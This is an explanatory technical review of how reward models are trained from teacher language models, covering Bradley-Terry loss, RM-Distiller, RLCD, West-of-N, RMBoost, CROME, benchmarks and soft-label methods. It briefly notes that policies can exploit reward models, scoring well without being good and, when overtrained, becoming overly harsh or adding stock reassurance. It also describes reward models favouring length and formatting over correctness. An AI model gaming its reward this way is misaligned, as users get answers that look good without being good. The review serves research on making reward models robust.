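# Training reward models from teacher language models with graded and structured signals

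## Reward models, teachers and what a single preference label leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in post-training, the phase after a language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, so developers train the reward model on many such comparisons. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its score. The language model trained this way is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more.

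The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. As Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers then collect comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt with two answers and records which is better. To build the reward model, they take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) into a single number. They adjust the weights until preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they train the policy, which is the model that will answer users. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward is only a stand-in for quality, the policy can find text that scores well without being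 good, so developers add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model.

Humans supplied the comparisons at first, but many developers now ask a large language model for them instead. That model is the teacher. The student, usually a smaller model, learns from the teacher's judgements and becomes the reward model. Researchers call this process distillation.

### The Bradley-Terry model

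Most reward models of this kind rest on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of $i$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

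The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first answer, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities because they depend only on the gap, so a reward of 4.5 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

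Fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives the Bradley-Terry loss for a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the reward gap is 0, 0.05 when the gap is 3, and 3.05 when the gap is −3, which means the student ranks the pair in the wrong order. Training pushes the gap wider with strength $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is large when the order is wrong, small when it is already right, and never quite zero.

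### Two pairs with the same label

Suppose the prompt is how to get the last element of a list `L` in Python. In one pair, the preferred answer is `L[-1]` and the other is `L[0]`, which is wrong because it returns the first element. In a second pair, the preferred answer is again `L[-1]`, but the other is `L[len(L)-1]`, which also works and is only slightly clumsier. A judge scoring out of ten might give 9 and 2 to the answers in the first pair, and 9 and 8 to those in the second.

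The binary label is the same for the near tie and the blunder. If the student starts with equal rewards, each pair contributes a loss of 0.69 and the same gradient on the reward gap, and training keeps widening both gaps. A careful judge might give the preferred response in the near tie only a 55% chance of being better, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 0.2, but the label doesn't include that information, so training has no signal to stop there.

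Disagreement among annotators can preserve the strength of a preference. If a hundred people compare the two correct answers and 55 pick the first, the total loss over those records is lowest at a gap of about 0.2. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling for several older human test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. A teacher model largely removes this disagreement. When set to always take the most probable next token, it will return much the same verdict every time it sees the same pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. Some averaging across similar pairs remains, but a binary label from a teacher plausibly discards more information than one from a crowd.

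Annotators commonly mark their preference between two answers on a graded scale. Some early work used eight levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, developers still usually reduce these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of each preference.

### What else a teacher can supply

A capable language model can do much more with the Python question than pick the better answer. It can give the strength of its preference, as two scores or as a probability. It can correct the bad answer by changing `L[0]` to `L[-1]`, which produces a pair of answers that differ only in that index. It can explain that index 0 returns the first element, when the user asked for the last. It also assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a good answer. That is many thousands of numbers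 per position, compared with the single bit in a preference label, though developers who use a closed model usually cannot access the full distribution.

AI labelling produced graded preferences from the start. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm, and they coined the term RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for the method. They showed a feedback model a conversation, a written principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and two answers marked (A) and (B), and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels. When trained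 for too long, the policies became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, which can happen when a policy learns its reward model's quirks.

Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's probabilities as training targets, and when the model answered without reasoning first, these soft labels did much better than labels of 0 and 1. They also had a model critique and revise its own answers, but they used the revisions to train the policy directly, not to build pairs for the reward model. So AI feedback did not start with binary labels. Binary labels may have spread partly because judges now tend to explain themselves before choosing, and Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning pushes the model's probabilities close to 0 or 1.

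### Why distil a teacher at all

If the teacher is the better judge, it could score the policy's answers directly, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify two obstacles in *RM-Distiller*, the price of the calls and the delay. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent, so a teacher can label ten thousand pairs for under $100. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than that. In one of Zhou and colleagues' configurations, each batch holds 256 prompts with eight answers apiece, so the teacher would have to score 2,048 answers before the policy could learn from the batch. At just under a cent each, that is about $20 a batch, and long runs go through thousands of batches. The hardware would also sit idle until the scores came back. A small student runs on the developer's own machines, and Zhou and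 colleagues trained theirs in about three GPU hours.

Lambert notes that language models acting as judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests made for reward models, so the teacher is not always the better scorer. The student also picks up the teacher's faults along with its judgement. One documented fault is that language models rate their own answers above those of other models.

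### What RewardBench and RM-Bench measure

Two test sets recur throughout this literature. Both consist of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%.

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 such pairs in four sections. Chat holds fairly easy comparisons, many of them between a strong model's answer and a weak one's. Chat Hard holds trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety tests whether refusals score higher on dangerous requests and lower on harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning pairs correct code and mathematics with flawed versions. The original score also includes a section of older preference data at half weight, but Zhou and colleagues leave it out. Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, so a score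 near 50% there has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. The benchmark has also become easy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor with new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

When a test pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to prevent this. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both good and bad. They obtained the errors by prompting it to slip in a falsehood, or by sampling until it got a problem wrong. In one example, an existing reward model gave a reward of 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer false, lowered the reward to 4.47.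 Adding a clause of padding to the false answer raised its reward to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues prepared each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one, which gave nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers comparisons in which both answers share a style, easy accuracy covers those in which the better answer is longer or more formatted, and hard accuracy covers those in which the worse answer is. In the chat portion, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489. Among the nearly 40 reward models they tested in 2024, even a leading one scored only 46.6% when style favored the worse answer.

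Neither benchmark measures the size of the reward gap. A student that learned exactly how much better one answer is than another would score higher only if that knowledge also helped it rank more pairs correctly.

### RM-Distiller and how far to trust its ablation

Most studies of richer teacher signals examine one signal at a time, but RM-Distiller combines three. Zhou and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's score gap between two answers, add pairs in which the teacher has improved a rejected answer with minimal edits, and apply generative regularisation, an extra loss that keeps the student able to predict the teacher's text.

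Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from Skywork-Preference-v0.2, a public collection of preference pairs. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters. The teachers were GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-14B, an open model used with its reasoning mode off. Each teacher trained its own students. In the unlabelled scenario, they kept only the prompts. Four open models of seven to nine billion parameters wrote new answers, and the teacher scored two of them, chosen at random, from 1 to 10 to determine which was better. In the labelled scenario, they kept the original pairs and labels but dropped every pair where the teacher disagreed with the label, so the training set could differ between teachers.

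Zhou and colleagues' ablation adds the parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributes. It starts with the plain Bradley-Terry student, then adds score gaps, refined pairs and regularisation, in that order. The gain reported for regularisation therefore applies when the other two are already in place, and the ablation does not include refined pairs under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Zhou and colleagues also add the refined pairs to the original ones, so this step seems to enlarge the training set as well as improve it.

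Each step adds between 1.2 and 4.1 points, depending on teacher and benchmark. On RewardBench, refined pairs add the most with GPT-4o as teacher, and score gaps add the most with Qwen3-14B. Zhou and colleagues report one score per configuration, without repeated runs or error bars. In another of their experiments, changing only the minimum score gap for keeping a refined pair moved the RewardBench average between 79.0 and 80.2 with no steady trend, which gives some idea of the noise. They also compared settings such as this one on the same benchmarks they use to report results, which tends to inflate the final scores. A gain of one or two points is therefore very weak evidence that a step helps, and the evidence for ranking the three components is weaker still. The full method scores eight to nine points above the plain student on RewardBench, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

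The plain students' results on RM-Bench are more striking than any step of the ablation. The table shows the unlabelled scenario alongside two hypothetical scorers.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry student, GPT-4o as teacher | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| Bradley-Terry student, Qwen3-14B as teacher | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

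Both students score closer to the style-only scorer than to random guessing. The same student, trained with the same loss on the dataset's own pairs and labels and no teacher, scores 64.5 on Normal, almost unchanged, and 43.2 on Hard. The two scenarios differ in the source of both the labels and the answers, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Zhou and colleagues point to the answers as the cause. Answers from separate models differ in length, formatting and wording as well as in quality, and a student can fit most of the labels by learning style alone.

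## Building response pairs that differ in quality and little else

The usual way to make a preference pair is to sample two answers independently and have the teacher pick the better one. Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, so the teacher's pick is close to a guess. When the answers come from different models, the student can learn style instead of quality, as the plain students in RM-Distiller seem to have done.

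A simplified student shows how this happens. Let its reward be a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as correctness and length, so that $r(x,y) = w \cdot f(x,y)$. One training step on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,\big(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the preferred answer is correct and also 300 tokens longer than a wrong one, the weights on correctness and length both rise, and nothing in the pair shows which of them earned the label. If the preferred answer is a copy of the rejected one with the mistake fixed, only the weight on correctness rises. That is the argument for contrastive pairs, which differ in quality and as little as possible in anything else.

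By the same formula, a feature with the same value in both answers gets no update, so training on pairs of equal length will not correct a student that already overvalues length.

### Taking the label from the prompt

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) deals with unreliable labels by removing the judge. It makes two copies of a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply. In one copy, a short note in brackets asks for a harmless response, and in the other it asks for a harmful one. A language model continues both, and the reply to the "harmless" prompt becomes the preferred answer without anyone comparing the two. This works only if the model follows the note reliably enough to make the labels more accurate than a judge's. The two prompts are kept almost identical because any other difference could carry over into the answers.

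Yang and colleagues generated pairs with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, open models from Meta that were not trained to follow instructions. In both cases, the policy they then trained was LLaMA-7B. The three tasks were giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and writing story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts for each. They mainly compared RLCD with RLAIF, in which the same LLaMA model samples two answers to one prompt and then judges them. They also tried a hybrid that keeps RLCD's answers but has the model relabel them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with ordinary RLCD.

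| RLCD compared with | Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | LLaMA-7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| RLAIF | LLaMA-30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| RLCD answers, relabelled | LLaMA-7B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| RLCD answers, relabelled | LLaMA-30B | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

Human raters, who compared 200 outputs per task, also strongly favoured RLCD over RLAIF at 7B and saw only small differences at 30B. The relabelled rows are more informative because they keep the same answers and change only the source of the labels. LLaMA-7B could not reliably recognise a bad answer, even though it could write one on request. LLaMA-30B judged well enough that its labels gave better results on helpfulness and outlines than labels assigned by prompt. Current teachers judge far better than LLaMA-30B, so avoiding the judge probably no longer helps much.

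The labels from the prompt were not very accurate either. Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs. On harmlessness, the RLCD models matched the human labels 52.4% of the time at 7B and 55.9% at 30B, barely better than guessing. They looked good mainly in comparison with the RLAIF models, which did worse than guessing, at 35.6% and 45.7%. On helpfulness, the two methods were within four points at 7B and almost level at 30B.

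Opposed prompts also leave the style problem largely unsolved, because the two answers respond to the same conversation but share no text. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the harmless reply has four sentences and the harmful one has two, so a student could learn from it that longer replies are better.

### Choosing the best and worst of many samples

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) still uses a judge but gives it easier comparisons. The method trains a base preference model on existing comparisons, samples 64 answers to each new prompt from the policy, and runs a tournament to find the best and the worst, which form a new pair. It then trains the final reward model on equal numbers of existing and new pairs.

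They also prove a bound on how often the label is right. Let $P_\theta$ be the base model's preference probability and $P^*$ the true one, and assume that they never differ by more than $\epsilon$ on any pair. As the number of samples grows, the base model becomes at least as confident about the selected pair as about any other pair $(a,b)$, so

$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \;\ge\; P_\theta(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(a \succ b) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(a \succ b) - 2\epsilon.$$

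If there is some pair for which the true preference is certain, the label is right with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, which is 80% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The assumption is demanding because it has to hold for every pair. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers may select the ones the base model is most wrong about. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report no sign of it with up to 64 samples.

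On a set of Reddit posts with summaries, a reward model trained on the base data alone agreed with human raters 70.9% of the time. Adding pairs of random samples labelled by this base model lowered agreement to 70.2%. Pairing the best answer with a random one gave 69.5%, and pairing the best with the worst gave 72.5%. This gain of 1.6 points is respectable, since doubling the human data typically adds about one. Pace and colleagues attribute part of the gain to sampling the answers from the policy itself, which trains the reward model on the kind of text it will later score.

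Since one model writes both answers, the student cannot predict the label by recognising which model wrote each one. Differences in length and formatting remain, and selection can make them larger. If the base model favours long answers, the best of 64 will tend to be one of the longest and the worst one of the shortest. The label then reflects the base model's preferences more reliably, but length also becomes a more reliable predictor of the label.

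### Editing an answer up or down

When the second answer is an edited version of the first, the two can share most of their text. Yang and colleagues had suggested something close to this, proposing that developers with a strong judge might push the two answers closer together to create harder examples. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, built pairs by editing, though they did not aim for small edits. Their method has four steps:

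1. A language model writes an answer to the prompt.
2. The developer decides in advance whether the second answer should be better or worse.
3. The model receives the first answer, that decision and a list of quality aspects. For question answering, the list covers relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The model picks a few aspects and writes a second answer that is better or worse on them.
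4. Optionally, a language model compares the two answers, and the developer drops the pair if the verdict contradicts the planned label.

Shen and colleagues want the second answer to be clearly distinct from the first, so it may differ on several aspects at once. When they replaced the list of aspects with a general request for a good or bad response, accuracy on the question-answering set fell from 68.0% to 63.7%.

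They defend the method with an argument about probabilities. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on correctly labelled natural pairs with each pair's loss multiplied by a factor $\beta$, the probability of the pair under the synthetic process divided by its probability under the natural one. Ideally $\beta$ is 1 everywhere. For RMBoost,

$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(l)}{\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)},$$

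where $l$ is the planned label, $I$ is the editing instruction and $\Pr^*$ gives the probability that the label is true. The right-hand fraction compares how likely the second answer is as an edit and as a fresh answer. Shen and colleagues cancel the left-hand fraction, on the grounds that a developer can swap the two answers in a pair along with the label and so balance the labels. Swapping does balance them across the dataset, but it cannot make a false label true. If an edit meant to spoil an answer leaves it better, $\Pr^*$ is close to zero and $\beta$ becomes enormous, which is exactly the fault that they find in RLAIF.

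Some of the planned labels may also be false. When Shen and colleagues ran the optional check, the judge disagreed with the planned label on about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and under 5% of RLCD's. They suggest that RLCD's labels are easier to confirm because RLCD changes one aspect at a time. The judge also makes mistakes, so the rate does not show how many labels were false, and using the judge brings back some of the noise that the method was meant to avoid. Skipping the check lowered accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.2 points on two datasets and did not change it on the third.

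The RMBoost experiments used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to write the pairs, and trained four small reward models on each of three datasets. When the synthetic pairs were mixed with the original ones, RMBoost beat RLAIF and West-of-N in all twelve cases. It beat RLCD in eleven and tied in one, but the difference was under a point in seven of the twelve. Reward models trained only on synthetic pairs generally did worse than those trained only on original pairs, and in a small trial, a mixture with seven synthetic pairs for every original one lowered accuracy. Editing used about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

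RMBoost's preferred answers tend to be longer than its rejected ones, roughly as in the original data. Shen and colleagues count this resemblance as a strength. It helps on test pairs with the same skew, but it doesn't teach the student to ignore length.

Zhou and colleagues tested RMBoost in their own setting, with each teacher editing its own answers. In the unlabelled scenario with GPT-4o as teacher, RMBoost scored 67.3 on RewardBench, below the plain Bradley-Terry student's 70.3. With Qwen3-14B as teacher, it scored 75.2, above the plain student's 71.8. About half of each difference comes from the Reasoning section, so the two teachers may differ in how well they plant errors in code and mathematics. However, each setting was run only once, which is too little to establish this. In the labelled scenario, RMBoost beat the plain student with both teachers.

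### Repairing the rejected answer

In RM-Distiller, Zhou and colleagues use contrastive refinement, which aims to improve an answer that has already lost a comparison while changing little of it. The teacher first writes its own answer to the prompt as a reference. Given the prompt, the reference and the rejected answer, it then explains why the rejected answer is worse and how to improve it. Finally, it rewrites the rejected answer, with instructions to preserve the structure and keep the edit distance (the amount of text inserted, deleted or replaced) as low as possible. The rewrite and the rejected answer form a new pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

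In their Python example, the rejected answer is "You can use L[0] to access the last element of a list." The teacher's reference explains that negative indexing counts from the end and that −1 is the last item. Pairing the reference with the rejected answer would give the student several differences to learn from. The reference is better only because it is correct, but it also names the language, explains a rule and omits the code the user should type. The rewrite changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` and keeps the other eleven words, so the index is the only difference the student can use to fit the label.

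The method assumes that the teacher can find the fault and that a small change can fix it. Both conditions hold for a wrong index, but they may not hold for an essay with a mistaken premise. In that case, the teacher has to choose between keeping the edit small and producing a good answer.

Zhou and colleagues keep a rewrite only if it contains at least one edit and scores more than 3 points above the rejected answer on a ten-point scale. The teacher scores the rewrite using the rejected answer's score as an anchor. The 3-point threshold excludes repairs of any answer that scored 7 or more, since even a perfect rewrite would gain at most 3 points. The refined pairs therefore teach the student about clear failures rather than near ties such as `L[-1]` and `L[len(L)-1]`.

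With Qwen3-14B as teacher, moving the threshold between 0 and 4 barely changed the reported RewardBench average, which peaked at 80.2 with a threshold of 3. However, the four section scores listed for a threshold of 0 average 76.9, not the reported 79.2, so one of those numbers must be wrong. If the section scores are correct, accepting every improvement, however small, lowers the average by more than three points compared with the best threshold, and the filter helps more than the reported averages suggest.

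### Gains from refined pairs and the trade on RM-Bench

In the ablation, adding refined pairs raised the RewardBench average from 72.7 to 76.8 with GPT-4o as teacher and from 75.7 to 78.7 with Qwen3-14B. With GPT-4o, the Reasoning score rose by 9.9 points and Chat Hard by 2.4, while with Qwen3-14B, Chat Hard rose by 9.8 points and Reasoning fell slightly.

The RM-Bench results say more about how the student changed.

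| Teacher | Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sampled only | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | Sampled and refined | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sampled only | 89.6 | 63.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sampled and refined | 88.8 | 65.4 | 30.3 |

With GPT-4o, the student gained 15.6 points on Hard and lost 11.1 on Easy, as would happen if it relied less on style. Let $q$ be the contribution of quality to the average reward gap and $s$ that of style. The average gap is then $q+s$ on Easy, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, $q-s$ on Hard, where the worse answer has it, and $q$ on Normal, where the styles match. A smaller $s$ lowers accuracy on Easy, raises it on Hard and leaves Normal unchanged. If individual gaps are normally distributed around these averages, the GPT-4o figures imply that $s$ fell from 1.11 to 0.62 standard deviations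 while $q$ stayed at about 0.22. The student relied less on style but got no better at telling right from wrong on this test. It had earned many of the lost Easy points only because the better answer was also the more elaborate one.

The trade-off is worthwhile for reinforcement learning because a policy can always add length and formatting if they raise its reward. With Qwen3-14B as teacher, the same calculation gives a smaller drop in $s$, from 0.96 to 0.87, and a small rise in $q$. In both cases, the student still usually prefers the wrong answer when that answer is more elaborate, as shown by scores of 34.6 and 30.3 on Hard, well below the 50 expected by chance.

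### More data, or better data?

Refinement also enlarges the training set, so part of its gain could come from the extra data. Zhou and colleagues do not run a control with the same number of extra ordinary pairs. In another of their experiments, increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 raised the plain student's RewardBench average from 50.3 to 70.3 with GPT-4o and from 64.6 to 71.8 with Qwen3-14B, or about six and two points per doubling. Returns usually shrink as a dataset grows, but by this rough estimate one more doubling could still account for much of the 4.1 and 3.0 points that refinement added.

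The shift on RM-Bench with GPT-4o seems to come from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs. Ten times as many sampled pairs raised the plain student's Hard score by 3.3 points, from 10.3 to 13.6, and also raised its Easy score. The refined pairs raised Hard almost five times as much and lowered Easy. The evidence is weaker with Qwen3-14B, where the tenfold increase added 4.6 points on Hard and the refined pairs added 5.0.

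Refinement also creates a new shortcut, because the edited answer is always the preferred one. In the unlabelled scenario, a smaller open model wrote the entire rejected answer, while the preferred answer contains some of the teacher's wording. A student could fit these labels by recognising that wording, or the places where new text joins old. Zhou and colleagues do not test for this. They could have the teacher reword answers without improving them and check whether their rewards rise. RMBoost weakens the shortcut by editing in both directions, so that edited answers are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, though deliberate errors may still look different from natural ones.

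### Counterfactual pairs and ties

As the weight formula shows, contrastive pairs still do not correct a preference for style that the student already has. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with CROME, a method that adds pairs labelled as ties.

In CROME, a language model lists the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to change one of them and as little else as possible, improving the answer if it is weak on that attribute and degrading it if it is strong. The better version becomes the preferred response in the pair. Srivastava and colleagues call the rewrites approximate counterfactuals because each one approximates the same answer with only that attribute changed. The method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance.

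To make a tie, they take two existing answers and attach them to an unrelated question. If the question is how long to boil an egg, `L[-1]` and `L[0]` are equally useless, and any difference in reward must come from something other than quality. The loss for such a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\text{gap}) + \log \sigma(-\text{gap})\big].$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the student gives both answers the same reward, and rises to 1.55 when the rewards differ by 3. If one answer is longer and the student rewards length, the loss reduces the weight the student puts on length. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

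Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with answers rated by GPT-4, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits. Compared with plain Bradley-Terry training, CROME raised the RewardBench average from 79.1 to 85.5 for a student with nine billion parameters, from 72.7 to 80.8 for one with seven billion, and from 65.5 to 72.5 for one with two billion. It beat RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs to reduce the student's reliance on irrelevant features, by smaller margins of 2.0, 2.6 and 5.5 points respectively. CROME led RRM by a wide margin in Safety for all three students, but RRM did better on Chat Hard with the two larger ones. The paper reports low variation between training runs, which makes these gains more credible than equal gains from single runs.

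In their ablation, every version with ties did better than the version with only upgrades and downgrades. Besides using unrelated questions, they made ties by paraphrasing an answer and by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched the preferred one. Both kinds of rewriting risk changing the quality by accident, which would make the tie label false. Unrelated questions avoid this risk because they require no rewriting, and they gave the best RewardBench average. Matching the content worked best on reWordBench, which rewords RewardBench's items without changing their meaning.

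Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the student's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that changing a quality attribute leaves style unchanged. They acknowledge elsewhere that this assumption often fails in real text, where making an answer clearer may also change its length. The unrelated-question ties partly deal with this problem, because some of them reuse an answer and its edited version under a question that neither addresses. The two versions still differ in length and in any traces of editing, but are labelled a tie.

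The same step would be easy to add to contrastive refinement, since it needs only the refined pairs and other prompts from the dataset. It would not remove the shortcut completely, because a student could still learn to reward traces of editing only when the answer fits the question.

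## Getting graded judgements from the teacher

Once the pairs exist, the developer needs a grade for each one. The grade can be a soft label, which is the probability that one answer is better than the other, or a score gap, which is the size of the difference. In the Python example, a teacher could be almost certain that `L[-1]` is better than `L[len(L)-1]` and still score them 9 and 8, because the improvement is small. The Bradley-Terry model does not separate probability from size, since it treats a stronger answer as one that wins more often.

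A developer can get a grade from the teacher in at least five ways. The choice depends mostly on whether the developer can read the teacher's token probabilities or only its text.

| What the teacher does | How the developer computes the grade | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "1" or "2" | Normalise the probabilities of the two tokens | Token probabilities |
| Scores one answer from 1 to 10 | Weight each score by its probability | Token probabilities |
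| Writes a score for each answer | Subtract one from the other | Text |
| Gives many sampled verdicts on a pair | Count them | Text, with many calls per pair |
| Picks a phrase such as "slightly better" | Convert the phrase to a number | Text |

### Reading token probabilities

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took soft labels from Google's PaLM 2 models. For summaries, their prompt gives instructions, the original text and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and it ends with "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be "1" or "2". Instead of letting the model pick, they read the probability of each token and divide by the sum:

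$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{p(\text{“1”})}{p(\text{“1”}) + p(\text{“2”})}.$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, and spreads the other 0.10 over unrelated tokens, the soft label is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60.

Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-4o as giving no access to token probabilities. But a soft label needs only two of these probabilities, so an interface that returns them for only the few most likely next tokens is usually enough.

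The same idea works for a scale. Lee and colleagues also asked the model to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, read the probability of each score and took the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y).$$

They used this number directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but a developer can also use it to grade pairs. Suppose the teacher gives `L[-1]` a score of 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and gives `L[len(L)-1]` the same scores with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the teacher gave only its most probable score, both answers would get 8. The expected scores are 8.1 and 7.9, which keep a small gap in the right direction. Some models split numbers into single digits, so 10 begins with the same token as 1. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

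### Written scores, counts and named grades

When only the teacher's text is available, the simplest method is to ask it for scores. Zhou and colleagues show the teacher a question with both answers and ask it to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The teacher writes two numbers from 1 to 10, with no explanation. One call therefore gives both the label and the score gap, but the gap is only in whole points.

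Another method is to ask the same question many times, with sampling turned on so that the verdict can vary. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, drew ten verdicts per pair from Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta. If eight of the ten favour the first answer, the obvious soft label is 0.8. They computed a margin instead:

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ verdicts favour the first answer. Eight out of ten gives 0.6, a unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. The loss then asks for a wider reward gap on pairs with a larger margin.

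This formula discards the direction of the vote, so two out of ten also gives 0.6. In Padmakumar and colleagues' data, the direction comes from an existing human label. If all ten verdicts contradict that label, the margin is still 1, and the student must widen the gap in favour of the human's choice. Using the count as a soft label would avoid this.

Ten verdicts also give a rough estimate. If the teacher would pick an answer 70% of the time, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 14 points. Padmakumar and colleagues' sampling setting may distort the count further, because it keeps only the most probable tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. If the verdict is a single token and the teacher gives one answer a probability of 0.92, the other answer is never sampled and all ten verdicts agree. For single-token verdicts, reading the probability takes less compute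 and is more exact. Counting is more useful when the teacher generates reasoning before each verdict, since different samples can then follow different arguments.

To test the result, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44 pairs, it stayed at 0.80. A correlation near 0.6 on 106 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement at best.

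Named grades come from work with human annotators. For Meta's Llama 2, people marked whether an answer was significantly or only slightly better, and a developer can offer a teacher the same options. But the loss needs numbers, and the phrase "slightly better" doesn't specify one. A small set of human labels could supply it. If people agree with the teacher on 58% of the pairs it marks "slightly better", then 0.58 is a reasonable soft label for that phrase.

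### Swapping the order of the answers

Language models often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual correction is to ask twice, once in each order, and average the results. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.55 when A comes second. The soft label is

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.55}{2} = 0.675.$$

Both numbers have to refer to A, not to the first position. A is answer 2 in the second call, so the developer has to read the probability of "2" there.

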